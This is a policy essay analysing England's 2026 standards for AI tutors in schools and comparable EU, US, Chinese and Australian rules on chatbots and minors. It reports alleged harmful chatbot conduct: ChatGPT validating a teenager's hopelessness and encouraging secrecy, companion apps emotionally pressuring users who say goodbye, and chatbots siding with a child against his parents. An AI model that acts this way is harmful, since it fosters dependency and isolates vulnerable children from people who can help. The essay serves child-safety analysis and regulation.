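The standards are guidance and apply only in England. The first edition dates from January 2025, according to the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), the web page that introduces them. The 2026 update added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should ‘detect signs of learner distress’*, describes the new standards as "non-statutory", so they carry less weight than *Keeping children safe in education*, which schools must have regard to.

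The Department for Education wrote the standards mainly for companies that develop AI products or supply them to schools, though schools can also use them when choosing a product. Ignoring the standards is not in itself illegal, but some of them overlap with data protection law and other legislation. The supplier that deals with the school is responsible for the whole product, even if another company made the language model. For example, a small firm that supplies a tutor built on OpenAI's model is responsible if the tutor tells a pupil "I missed you".

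The standards cover products that companies market or make available for use in education. A tutor sold only to parents appears to fall outside them, even if a child uses it for homework.

Campaigners wanted stronger measures. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* reports that the government rejected schools bill amendments that would have set clear standards for classroom technology. Ministers said at the time only that they would "consider consulting" on a certification scheme for AI tools.

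The consultation began on 10 November 2026. According to Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, the Department would run the scheme itself, and participation could become a legal requirement if too few companies join. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools and would require companies to minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children. Until the scheme exists, a school has to trust the supplier or test the tutor itself.

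### A tutor that doesn't act like a person

The section on emotional and social development is meant to prevent emotional dependence and other harms. These are its main rules on what a tutor may say and remember. "I think" and "You can trust me" are the Department's own examples, and the others are invented.

| Rule | A reply that would break it | Why the rule makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't imply feelings, consciousness or personhood | "I missed you" | The child may believe that the tutor shares the bond |
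| Avoid "I" statements outside framed roleplay | "I think you should try twelfths" | "I" suggests that somebody is there |
| Don't try to build a personal relationship | "We're a great team, aren't we?" | The child may come to depend on the tutor |
| Don't prompt personal or emotional disclosures | "How are things at home?" | The child may confide in software instead of someone who can help |
| Don't undermine or replace other support | "You can trust me" | The child may stop turning to people |
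| Remember only what learning or monitoring requires | "Is your gran out of hospital yet?" | The child may mistake stored notes for care |

Chantler-Hicks reports a speech in which Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, announced the update and gave a reason for the rules on human-like AI. She said AI that mimics human social cues can lead children to trust it and confide in it to an unhealthy degree. She thought this mattered most for younger pupils and those with special educational needs.

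Most of these rules address harms that families have alleged. A ban on replies that isolate a pupil would cover the message ChatGPT allegedly sent about Adam Raine's brother. It should also cover "Your mum is way too protective", since children usually rely on their parents for support.

The evidence for banning "I" is weaker. Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't isolate the pronoun's effect, and some children in Jayathilake and Ma's review treated even a lagoon as if it had human qualities. A tutor that says "this system suggests twelfths" could still seem like somebody to a 12-year-old. But the rule has little downside, and a supplier can check compliance automatically, which is much harder with a rule like "don't build a relationship".

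Roleplay is exempt if it serves the lesson, has a time limit and is clearly marked as roleplay on the screen. Without this exemption, a French tutor couldn't play a waiter who says "je m'appelle Luc". If the pupil then asks whether Luc likes them, the tutor should drop the role before answering, because the question is no longer part of the lesson.

### Letting the pupil leave

The standards call for default time limits but don't give a number of minutes. The tutor should first suggest breaks. When the pupil reaches the hard limit, the tutor should end the session and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. A teacher can override the limit but has to record why.

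A tutor also shouldn't try to keep a pupil who wants to leave. The Department specifically rules out asking persistent questions with no clear teaching purpose and changing how the tutor responds when a pupil tries to end a conversation.

Research on adults shows why a rule about goodbyes is worth having. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. In roughly four in ten, the chatbot responded with emotional pressure, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, acting hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, ignoring the goodbye or describing physically holding the user back. One of the six, a well-being app, did none of this, so language models don't inevitably produce such pressure.

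The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral reply. That figure makes the effect sound larger than it is, because few people write much after an ordinary goodbye. It is more troubling that people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The pressure also made them more likely to see the app as manipulative and to want to stop using it.

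No one has shown that children respond to the same extent, and a maths tutor isn't a companion app. But teenagers on Reddit have described characters that seemed upset when they left, and a 12-year-old has less practice than an adult at recognising such pressure. A supplier can check its tutor by typing "bye" at many points in a lesson and reading the replies. A reply such as "Wait, don't you want to see the trick for question 8?" should fail the check, even though it's about maths.

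The Department doesn't spell out what should happen if a pupil types "I don't want to go home tomorrow" a minute before the hard limit locks the tutor. The tutor can still lock, but the supplier should make sure that the alert goes out and that the locked screen shows how to reach a person, because a blank screen could feel like a punishment for speaking.

### Distress and manipulation

The mental health section asks the tutor to watch for seven signs of distress:

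- negative emotional cues in language or behaviour
- patterns of use that suggest a crisis, such as a sudden increase in requests for help
- references to mental health conditions
- mentions of suicide or self-harm
- spikes in night-time use
- phrases suggesting isolation, such as "no one will help"
- repeated refusal to end sessions

The response should depend on how serious the signs are, and can range from pointing the pupil to suitable support pages to alerting the school's safeguarding lead. The tutor should always direct the pupil to human help and never suggest secrecy. Phillipson linked the new standards to widely reported cases that raised concern about chatbots and self-harm.

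The section on manipulation covers products for teachers as well as pupils. It rules out flattery, deception, unjustified confidence, pressure to keep up with classmates, and the use of guilt or fear as motivation. Suppliers also shouldn't prolong use to raise engagement or revenue. The standards allow a completion badge, because the stakes are low and the pupil can see what it is for, but not a reward tied to a pupil's personal worth or social status.

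In *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (Tes, 2026), the education minister Paul Waugh raises the related worry that companies use "gamification" to increase screen time. A badge for finishing ten questions would probably meet the standards, but one for logging in thirty evenings in a row probably wouldn't, because it rewards returning to the tutor rather than learning something in particular.

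### A reply to "can we stay a bit longer?"

The two invented messages from the 12-year-old show how these rules work together. The pupil writes, "Nobody explains it like you, can we stay a bit longer?"

| Part of the standards | What it means for this reply |
| --- | --- |
| Personhood | The tutor can't say that it would love to stay or that the praise means a lot |
| Relationships | It doesn't treat the praise as friendship, and it mentions a person who can help |
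| Personal disclosures | It doesn't ask why the pupil wants to stay |
| Time limits | It ends on time, unless a teacher has allowed longer |
| Manipulation | It doesn't flatter the pupil or tease the next lesson |

If the session has reached its limit, the tutor could reply:

> "It's good that the explanation helped. Today's session has reached its limit, so it ends here. Question 7 is saved for next time, and your maths teacher can also go through it with you."

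If ten minutes are left, the tutor can say so and carry on with the maths. It can give the pupil more time without claiming to feel affection.

The teacher would see the session's length in a routine report, but one such message is no reason to alert anyone. If the pupil resists leaving on several evenings, the tutor should flag the pattern, because the Department lists reluctance to end sessions as a sign of concern. It expects the safeguarding lead to be notified when a pattern suggests that a pupil is forming a relationship with the tutor or becoming dependent on it.

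The standards don't specify how many evenings make a pattern. A school might start by having the teacher speak quietly to a pupil after three evenings in a fortnight, and involve the safeguarding lead if the pupil also mentions being lonely or unhappy. Those numbers are only a suggestion, and the school should change them once it sees how many pupils they pick out. It should also check how the detector classifies "Nobody explains it like you". A crude detector could confuse this with "no one will help" and report a happy pupil as isolated.

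### A reply to "Just tell my mum I finished"

The standards are harder to apply to this message. They bar suppliers' products from deceiving "the user", but here the user is the pupil, who wants to mislead their mother. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover her. The tutor should refuse anyway, because a school shouldn't send parents false reports, whatever it uses to write them.

The six words also contain no clear sign of distress, so the tutor has no obvious reason to start the mental health pathway. Asking "Are you scared of what will happen if it isn't done?" might reach a frightened child. But it would arguably break the rule against prompting emotional disclosures. This reply tries to leave an opening without asking:

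> "This tutor doesn't message parents, and it can't mark work as finished when it isn't. It has your answers to questions 1 to 6 so far. If you did the rest on paper, you can type in your answers. If there isn't time tonight, you can save a note for your teacher. If you're ever worried about something at home, Ms Khan, who looks after pupils' safety, can help."

The first sentence is true only if the school has set up the tutor that way. A frightened pupil also learns from it that the tutor won't report them to their mother. The reply then allows that the pupil may really have finished, and offers a next step if they haven't. The mention of Ms Khan comes last and applies to any worry, so it isn't an accusation against the mother.

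The tutor tells the mother nothing, and the teacher sees in the usual way that the work is unfinished. If the pupil answers "she'll hit me", the tutor should alert Ms Khan at once and tell the pupil it is doing so. "Talk to your family about it" would be a dangerous stock reply to this child, although the Department's general advice lists family among the people a distressed pupil can turn to.

A strict reader could still object that the sentence about home invites a disclosure. The Department seems to expect such disagreements. In the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the university and the Department ask for invented examples of products that meet the standards, fail them or raise doubts about how to apply them. A tutor that names the safeguarding lead without asking a question would make a useful borderline example.

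### Noticing distress without inviting it

A tutor that must detect pupils' feelings but mustn't ask about them can use only what pupils reveal unprompted. That still gives it plenty to detect, since it can respond to "I've been crying all day" without having asked "How was your day?" The two rules are compatible if the ban on prompting stops the tutor from starting a personal conversation but lets it ask a single safety question after a worrying remark. The Department should say so explicitly, because a cautious supplier may otherwise build a tutor that never checks whether a child is in danger.

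Children who only hint would still lose out. A teacher who notices that a pupil is unusually quiet can ask whether they're all right, but the tutor has to wait for the pupil to tell it. Waiting seems right for routine lessons, because a tutor that asked all its pupils about their feelings every evening would collect many secrets and could do nothing about most of them.

The list of seven signs creates the opposite problem, which is too many false alarms. If each sign wrongly flags 2% of the pupils who are fine in a given week, and the errors are independent, a pupil who is fine has a 13% chance of setting off at least one sign that week (1 − 0.98⁷). In a school of 1,000 pupils, that is about 130 pupils wrongly flagged each week. Real errors wouldn't be independent, since a pupil who often works late might set off several signs at once, but the total could still be far too many for one safeguarding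 lead to handle.

This is a good reason for the tiered response. A late night could lead to a reminder about breaks and a line in the weekly report, while a mention of suicide should go to a person immediately.

High-risk alerts should reach the safeguarding lead within "an agreed timescale". The school and the supplier need to agree on a timescale for nights and weekends too, because an alert about a spike in use at 2 a.m. does little good if nobody reads it until Monday.

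### Support that doesn't agree

The Department wants replies to distressed pupils to be "non-validating and non-pathologising" as well as supportive. "Non-pathologising" fairly clearly rules out telling a pupil who has had a bad week that they sound depressed. The standards don't define "non-validating", which makes it harder to interpret.

The Department probably means that a tutor shouldn't confirm a harmful belief, as ChatGPT allegedly did when it told Adam Raine that his hopelessness made sense. Psychologists commonly use "validating" to mean showing someone that their feeling is understandable, without necessarily agreeing with what they believe. If the Department means to rule this out too, a tutor's safest response to a crying child would be to ignore the distress and direct the child back to the work.

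Take a pupil who writes, "Everyone would be better off without me." The tutor mustn't reply, "I can see why you'd feel that way after today", which comes close to agreeing. This reply takes the message seriously without doing so:

> "Thank you for writing that down. It's important, and you don't have to deal with it alone. This tutor is alerting Ms Khan now. Is there an adult near you that you feel safe with? If you might be in danger, call 999."

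The question is about help, not the pupil's reasons, and the words "that you feel safe with" avoid sending the pupil to someone they fear. Specialists in children's mental health should check the wording before any school uses it. The Department already expects suppliers to involve such specialists in design and to publish a protocol for mental health crises.

Under the standards, when a filter blocks something harmful or inappropriate, the product should explain why in language that suits the user's age. Such an explanation would also have helped the child who told Gabbo "I love you".

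### Who sees what a child confides

To protect pupils, the Department expects products to log what pupils type and what the tutor replies. Teachers should get reports on how long each pupil uses the tutor, how often they ask it to do their thinking, and how personal their messages are.

The reports on personal messages shouldn't directly reveal the content. A teacher might see "family: mentioned three times this week" but not what the pupil said about their father. This is a sensible compromise because the teacher can still ask how things are going. But even the label reveals something, especially if the teacher opens the report on a classroom screen. A pupil who has never told anyone else about trouble at home may feel that the tutor has told the teacher about it.

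To limit the harm from monitoring, the standards have suppliers store only the information needed for monitoring and safeguarding, use it for nothing else and restrict access to authorised staff. They also refer to the data regulator's code for children's services, under which it should be clear to children when someone is monitoring them. Pupils who know they are monitored may write less, but discovering secret monitoring would teach them a worse lesson.

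American schools already monitor pupils' devices with AI. In Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025), a researcher named Laird says this software has caused false alarms and even led to students being arrested. She also points out that pupils who rely on a school device can't keep their messages private, unlike those with their own computers. These systems scan everything on a device, so this evidence doesn't apply directly to a tutor that scans only its own lessons.

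The English standards require the tutor's moderation to work on any device, including a pupil's own phone. This removes one form of unfairness, but poorer pupils may still be monitored more closely than richer ones. The government plans AI tutors for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils by the end of 2027, while families with more money can pay for a human tutor who doesn't report each week on how often their child mentions home.

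### Warmth without "I"

Removing the tutor's personality could make it less pleasant to learn from. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adolescents tended to rate the impersonal chatbot as less helpful. The Department's example of good phrasing ("this system generates suggestions from curriculum data") is much stiffer than anything that chatbot said, and a 9-year-old may not know what "curriculum data" means.

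But the rules still allow many friendly remarks with small changes. Where AutoTutor admitted that it didn't always explain things clearly, a compliant tutor can say, "That explanation wasn't clear. Here's another way to look at it." It can still praise specific work, so the main loss for the pupil is that the tutor no longer claims to care.

Researchers still need to test whether tutors teach less well when they avoid saying "I". They could give pupils two tutors that differ only in whether they say "I", then compare learning, use and attachment after a term. If pupils learned more from the tutor that says "I" and became no more attached to it, the Department would have good reason to relax the rule. The Department says that evidence may lead it to extend or modify this section.

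### What pupils, suppliers and human tutors made of the rules

Pupils had some say before the update. In *Generative AI in Education*, Davies describes discussions with over 1,000 students between 1 November and 15 December 2025. The students were in Years 6 to 13 (roughly ages 10 to 18) and came from 23 education settings across England.

In his commentary *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies says that pupils had raised the idea of a "schools mode" for AI, which he sees reflected in the rule that a tutor should give hints before answers. Pupils also wanted proof that tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used them. They expected the government to provide that assurance and wanted a say in the decisions.

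Davies argues that the pupils gave the new rules a powerful mandate. The pupils probably had less influence than this suggests, because the discussions ended only five weeks before the update. The Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides, also lists expert interviews and a literature review from the same period. In his commentary, Davies reports the pupils' views on answers and proof of safety, but not on whether they would like a tutor to be friendly. The Department could ask them that next, since the rules on affection will change what they see on the screen every day.

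Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which runs an AI platform for teachers, published a table showing how it met each standard. It had a head start because two of its executives had helped the Department develop the standards. Oak National Academy's *AI in education* describes Oak's tool for teachers as deliberately neutral and says that it doesn't encourage dependency. Both products have an easier task than a tutor for pupils, because a teacher planning a lesson is unlikely to ask the software to keep a secret.

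Davies suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new standards. One reason he gives is that companies build them on models tuned towards flattery and fast answers. Nobody seems to have checked systematically, and a supplier's own table can't prove that its tool meets the standards. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms, told a parliamentary committee that current approaches rely on documents and don't test whether systems operate safely in practice. It wants independent audits of what products do. For a tutor, an auditor could send each of the two invented messages fifty times, varying the mood and spelling, and count the replies that break a rule.

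Human tutors also fear that AI tutoring tools will lack oversight, which is partly why they asked the government to talk to them before introducing the tools (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). Tutors could lose work if schools buy software instead, but that doesn't make their worry wrong, since most of the protections in the standards depend on an adult reading a report.

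An *Open letter* to the prime minister and education secretary goes further and asks the government to pause the rollout. Its best point is that a safety certificate doesn't show that a tutor helps children learn, since a tutor could pass every test of how it says goodbye and still teach fractions badly.

The letter presents its evidence less fairly. It cites the harm from the plain chatbot in the Turkish experiment but leaves out the restricted tutor, which came much closer to meeting the English standards. The restricted tutor didn't measurably lower exam scores, but it didn't raise them either, so the experiment doesn't support a national rollout.

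### Singapore's Learning Assistant

Singapore's Ministry of Education provides its own tutor, the Learning Assistant, on its schools' online platform. Schoolbag's *Not all AI chatbots are the same* lists some of its safeguards. Teachers switch it on, supervise its use and set how many interactions each pupil gets. The tutor doesn't give direct answers, and it steers pupils back to the task when they get distracted. Under the ministry's guidelines, pupils shouldn't use chatbots for emotional support and should go to trusted adults or helplines instead.

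With a cap on messages instead of England's time limits, slow typists wouldn't run out of time, and pupils would have a reason not to use their messages on chat. But pupils who need many small hints may run out of messages before they understand the problem. A school could combine a generous cap on messages with a firm finishing time.

Singapore relies more on the teacher and less on the software. That suits a classroom, where a pupil can ask the teacher for help if the assistant just sends them back to the task. It would work much less well at home late at night, because an assistant that "always" points pupils back to the task would do so even when a pupil has just said something alarming. Schoolbag's list doesn't mention alerts for distress, but it is only partial, so the assistant may do more than the list suggests. The account also comes from the ministry's side and isn't an independent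 test.

### Khanmigo and Skye

Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, has more of a persona than the English standards would allow by default. It has a name and uses the first person, and Khan Academy has let pupils chat with simulated historical and fictional characters. Khanmigo's ordinary use of "I" wouldn't fall under the standards' exemption for roleplay, but an interview with a simulated Roman senator could if it had a time limit and was clearly framed as roleplay.

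Khan Academy comes closer to England's standards on oversight. It says that adults linked to a pupil's account can read the chats, and that software screens messages and notifies an adult about worrying ones. These adults can see more than they would in England's reports, which are meant to describe the kind of thing a pupil shared without showing the words. In a school the notification can go to staff, but at home the linked adult may be the parent a child has written about being afraid of.

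Third Space Learning sells English schools a spoken maths tutor called Skye. The company's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* goes through all 13 standards and uses Skye as its example of how a product can address them. Yet the Department wants suppliers to avoid names that could give an impression of personhood, and Skye is also a girl's name. A voice probably adds to that impression, although a pupil who struggles to read may need one.

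A school considering Skye could ask the company to show that the name and voice help pupils learn, and to try the same lessons with a plainer label such as "Maths tutor". The school could also listen to how a session ends when a pupil says they don't want to go.

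## Laws on simulated relationships with minors

Under England's standards, suppliers should not let a tutor build a relationship with a pupil, but ignoring the standards is not in itself illegal. The European Commission wants a binding rule. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would mainly stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on risky social networks and video platforms, but Article 14 deals with chatbots.

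In May 2026, the European Parliament's research service found that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, though its laws on AI, online platforms and personal data might apply (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). Regulators could already act under those laws. The independent researcher Zarkos gives the example of Italy's data protection authority, which ruled against the companion app Replika in April 2025 over transparency, its legal grounds for using data and weak age checks.

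None of those faults concerns attachment. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, explains that the existing ban on manipulative AI is also a poor fit because it requires "significant harm", which often excludes psychological harm. A regulator would therefore struggle to apply it to the case of a 12-year-old who has stopped seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company.

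### The duties in Article 14

Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that under-18s can use. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (quoted in Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Zarkos points out that this wouldn't ban a human-like manner, an emotional tone or a feeling of closeness. A chatbot could be warm if its warmth wasn't likely to make a child dependent.

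The article also contains more specific duties:

- Providers must test a system for risks to minors before launch.
- After launch, they must monitor harm and respond to serious incidents, though very small and small companies needn't do the monitoring.
- Children under 13 may use the system only through controls held by a parent or guardian.
- By default, the system may not use a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except for safety.
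- A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game must not switch itself on or appear prominently, and minors must be able to opt out easily.

Zarkos adds that Article 14 brings in measures against addictive design from elsewhere in the proposal. For social networks, those measures cover features that undermine a minor's decision to stop, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. If that part also applies to chatbots, it would bar a character from acting hurt when a teenager says goodbye.

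Providers of companions and chatbots could face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to settle their positions on the proposal and negotiate the final text. Two advisory committees also still have to give their opinions (National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act*). The Commission invited public comments until 3 December 2026 (Legal 500's *EU Kids Act*, 2026). On 20 November the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, largely welcomed the plans (Sozialticker's *EU KIDS ACT*). Most of the rules would apply six months after the regulation takes effect.

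### Dependency is hard to define and test

A provider would have to predict whether a design is "likely" to make children dependent, but it isn't clear what "likely" means here. Suppose 2% of a tutor's 100,000 pupils become so attached to it that losing it distresses them. Any one pupil is unlikely to become dependent, but 2,000 children would be. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, as Roeingh notes.

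Testing before launch can't establish whether a tutor will make children dependent, because dependency develops over weeks or months and each reply might pass a test by itself. A supplier could simulate forty evenings of tutoring and check whether the replies grow more intimate, but a simulated pupil can't become dependent.

Monitoring after launch would therefore give a regulator more information, which makes the exception for small companies hard to defend. Under the EU's usual definition, a small company has fewer than 50 staff, yet one that size could easily supply a tutor to hundreds of thousands of pupils. According to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act*, the Commission declined to exempt small firms from the Act as a whole because harm to minors doesn't depend on a provider's size, which is also a good reason against this exception.

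Roeingh also sees a gap in the article because it does not address how companies train models, and training can make a chatbot agreeable and apparently caring even if nobody designed it as a friend. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Article 14 covers "system behaviours" as well as design features, so a provider would have to deal with a chatbot's clinging replies even if they came from training. But the article would not help a school find out why its tutor had become clingy.

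Dependency is hard to define, which is a reason to write more of the rule in terms of what the chatbot does. Roeingh's examples of worrying behaviour include acting upset when a child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable and drawing the child away from people. An inspector can check for all three without judging whether a child is dependent. The general duty would still help against tricks nobody has thought to list, and the Commission could publish the specific examples as guidance.

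### Whether a dedicated tutor is covered

Article 14 would cover a tutor only if the tutor counts as a companion or a general chatbot and doesn't qualify for the education exemption.

Mondaq's *The EU's KIDS Act* paraphrases the definition of an AI companion as a system designed for sustained, personalised interaction that simulates or facilitates a social, emotional or interpersonal relationship. Any good tutor offers sustained, personalised interaction, so whether a tutor counts as a companion depends on whether it is designed to simulate or facilitate such a relationship. DinoCompanion, a robot whose makers want it to act as an attachment figure, clearly is, but a plain maths tutor isn't.

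A tutor might still count as a general conversational chatbot. The proposal exempts chatbots limited to a specialised task or a fixed set of functions, such as customer service. A tutor that discusses only fractions would probably be exempt, but one that also chats about a pupil's weekend might not be. This could discourage suppliers from building tutors that respond properly to a child who says "I've been crying all day", because a tutor that ignores the message looks more specialised. The final text should state that handling a child's distress doesn't turn a specialised tutor into a general chatbot.

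Lawyers differ in how they summarise the exemption for education, which matters most to schools. Legal 500's *Smiling Faces And Safer Online Spaces* (2026) gives the most detailed version, in which the exemption covers services designed primarily for education and operated by or on behalf of educational establishments or organisations. Other summaries mention only not-for-profit educational services, or services used purely for education within schools. A commercial supplier that runs a tutor on a school's behalf would be exempt under the detailed version but might not be under the not-for-profit one.

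If the detailed version is right, these are the likely results:

| Product | Likely position under Article 14 |
| --- | --- |
| A maths tutor that a supplier runs for a school | Exempt |
| The same tutor sold directly to parents | Not exempt unless the supplier counts as an educational organisation, but perhaps too specialised to be covered |
| A general chatbot that a pupil uses for homework | Covered |
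| A robot sold to families as both a teacher and a friend | Covered as an AI companion |

The KIDS Act might protect a child whose parents buy a tutor but not pupils who use the same tutor through their school. The EU's ban on inferring emotions draws the opposite boundary, protecting pupils who use a tutor for school but not those who use it independently. A tutor in an EU school could say "I missed you" every evening without breaching Article 14, though the EU's other laws on AI and data would still apply.

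Exempting schools makes some sense because they have teachers, safeguarding duties and a contract with the supplier. But these protect a pupil at ten at night only if someone has arranged for them to work at that hour. An exempt school should write the ban on simulated relationships into its contract, and could copy most of the wording from England's standards.

### What a tutor may remember

Memory is the hardest problem in Article 14 because a tutor needs it to teach. In the fractions example, the 12-year-old turned 1/4 into 1/12, changing the bottom number but not the top. A tutor that remembers this the next week can start with a picture of a quarter cut into three twelfths. Without that memory, it has to find the same mistake again, and the pupil may reasonably conclude that it doesn't listen.

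But remembering also makes a chatbot seem like someone who knows the child. Roeingh gives the examples of remembering yesterday's argument, a favourite song and a recurring fear. Recital 32, part of the proposal's explanatory introduction, also supports limiting memory because it lets a system collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

A system that forgets earlier conversations can also put a pupil at risk. Suppose a pupil writes on Sunday that they don't want to be alive, and on Monday types, "What's the point of fractions?" Without Sunday's message, Monday's looks like an ordinary complaint. For this reason, the proposal lets a system use earlier conversations where that is necessary for the minor's safety.

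As Zarkos describes the default, it restricts the use of both information and analysis from a minor's earlier interactions. "Analysis" would seem to include a note that a pupil forgets to change the top number. For a tutor that Article 14 covers, the likely effects are as follows:

| What the tutor would use | Under the proposed default |
| --- | --- |
| The pupil's attempts earlier in the same session | Probably allowed, if a whole session counts as one interaction |
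| A mistake with quarters from last week | Not allowed |
| A note that the pupil likes football or has a gran in hospital | Not allowed |
| Yesterday's message about suicide | Allowed where necessary for safety |
| A topic that a teacher chose after marking a paper test | Probably allowed, because it didn't come from the pupil's chats |

So the default would treat a mistake with fractions the same as a secret about the family. The European rule is stricter here than England's standards, which let a tutor remember whatever is needed for learning.

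It isn't clear who could change the default. That word suggests that a pupil or parent might switch memory on, but *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Michael Kyprianou & Co. LLC, says that providers may depart from these requirements only after establishing that the user is an adult. On that reading, a tutor covered by Article 14 could never draw on a 12-year-old's mistakes from last week, even if the pupil, parents and teacher all wanted it to.

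The safety exception could be too wide or too narrow. A company might claim that it needs every conversation for safety, as OpenAI partly does when it defends memory in its teen version, and then use the same history to make its replies more intimate. If regulators let companies reuse only explicit disclosures, the system could miss a slow change like the one Adam Raine's parents describe, which showed up in many fairly ordinary messages.

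Keeping the safety system's memory separate from the tutor's, as suggested earlier for ChatGPT, would help with both problems. On Monday, the safety system could alert the safeguarding lead and prompt the tutor to check whether the pupil is safe, without passing on anything else from Sunday. The pupil would get help, and the tutor wouldn't need to say "I've been thinking about you since last night".

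For schoolwork, the final text could allow a short record of topics and mistakes that the pupil can see and correct. The record would include "needs practice changing quarters into twelfths" but not that the pupil cried. It could still deepen attachment a little, since "you found this hard last week" implies a shared past. That risk seems acceptable for a tutor that can teach, especially if the wording makes clear that the software is reading a record.

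### California, New York, China and Australia

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, has applied since January 2026. A California Assembly committee analysis sets out its main duties. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI. In continuing conversations, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must report each year on their crisis referrals and protocols, using what the law calls "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law firm ZwillGen thinks keyword searches alone won't meet this requirement.

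SB 243 doesn't forbid a chatbot from simulating a relationship with a child. Its three-hour reminder also suits long conversations better than a tutor's short sessions. A pupil who used a chatbot for half an hour on forty evenings would spend 20 hours with it and might never get a reminder. The experiment with adolescents and the Reddit studies also suggest that telling a young person that a chatbot is artificial may not prevent attachment.

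California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but it has no general exemption for education. It could therefore cover a tutor that remembers a pupil's life and chats about it, but probably not one that only marks fractions.

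New York's law, signed in October 2026, comes closer to the two wishes in the invented messages because it addresses chatbots that claim human feelings or encourage secrecy. A supplier can test for both with a few messages, which is a clear advantage over the European wording. A rule against encouraging secrecy also fits the reply in which ChatGPT allegedly asked Adam Raine not to leave a sign for his family. It fits "Just tell my mum I finished" less well, because the pupil proposes the secret and the tutor would only be going along with it.

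New York has also had a more general law on AI companions since November 2025. It defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes but never asks about feelings would fall outside that definition without needing a special exemption. Article 14 doesn't leave room for the memory that a tutor needs.

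China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services, which imitate a person, have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact or make them dependent. Providers needed a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and they had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly spoke of suicide.

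That last duty goes further than a referral, because the child wouldn't have to make the call. It would be expensive for a small tutoring company, though a school could meet much of the need with someone on duty in the evening. The draft covered any service, educational or not, that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users, so a tutor that comforts a pupil as a friend would be more likely to be covered than one that only explains fractions.

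Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes in September 2025 that require AI companion chatbots to protect children from harmful material. The codes took effect in March 2026. A rule about harmful material wouldn't necessarily stop a chatbot from telling a child that it missed them. Whether such rules cover a tutor depends on what counts as a companion. Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* counts any chatbot that people can use for companionship or emotional support. A law with a definition that broad would cover nearly every tutor that can hold a conversation, so legislators would have to exempt education or accept that the rules apply in schools.

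### Objections to bans and age checks

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against much of this legislation for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. She accepts that recent child suicides show a need for effective rules, but objects that legislators are copying policies from social media, such as bans and age checks for everyone. She argues that these policies cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults without dealing with the actual harms. She also warns that nearly 100 state bills could impose conflicting duties on companies.

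She would prefer devices to carry a "child flag" that parents could switch on once and that apps would have to check. Chatbots then wouldn't need to collect more personal information to learn a user's age. She also recommends better parental controls, specific rules for conversations about suicide, clear definitions with exemptions, and more research.

Her objection to bans works well against the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress that would bar minors from AI companions and make companies verify that users are adults. As of August 2026, the full Senate had not yet voted on it. The digital rights group EFF acknowledges that lawmakers have narrowed the bill but still objects to its effects on privacy, online speech and parents' choices. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat also suggests that suddenly removing a chatbot can upset the children most attached to it.

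The objection applies less to Article 14, because teenagers could go on using chatbots and children under 13 could use them with a guardian's controls. A provider could also avoid checking ages by giving everyone the protected version. If it offered adults a different version, they might have to prove their age to get a chatbot that remembers them. The Commission wants checks that reveal only whether a person is over the age limit, which would reduce the loss of privacy if they work as intended.

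Parental controls and an optional flag would help many families, but like OpenAI's controls, they protect a child only if a parent sets them up. They also do not help a child who is afraid of a parent.

Ambrose advises legislators not to regulate time limits or "scapegoat" sycophancy. She has a point about time, since a daily limit wouldn't have stopped J.F.'s chatbots from criticising his parents within the time allowed. But the chatbots allegedly agreed with each of his complaints and then added to it, which a rule on sycophancy should address. Legislators can accept that sycophancy isn't the only cause of harm and still require companies to test whether a chatbot sides with a child after hearing only the child's account.

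### Rules for companions and use of general assistants

Other critics think that laws aimed at companion products miss the chatbots children actually use. Britain's government has proposed banning under-18s from chatbots designed for sexual role play. The law firm CMS reports criticism that this would overlook general companion apps, which can also foster dependency. According to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, the government has also promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on AI chatbots more widely, which would cover large general assistants.

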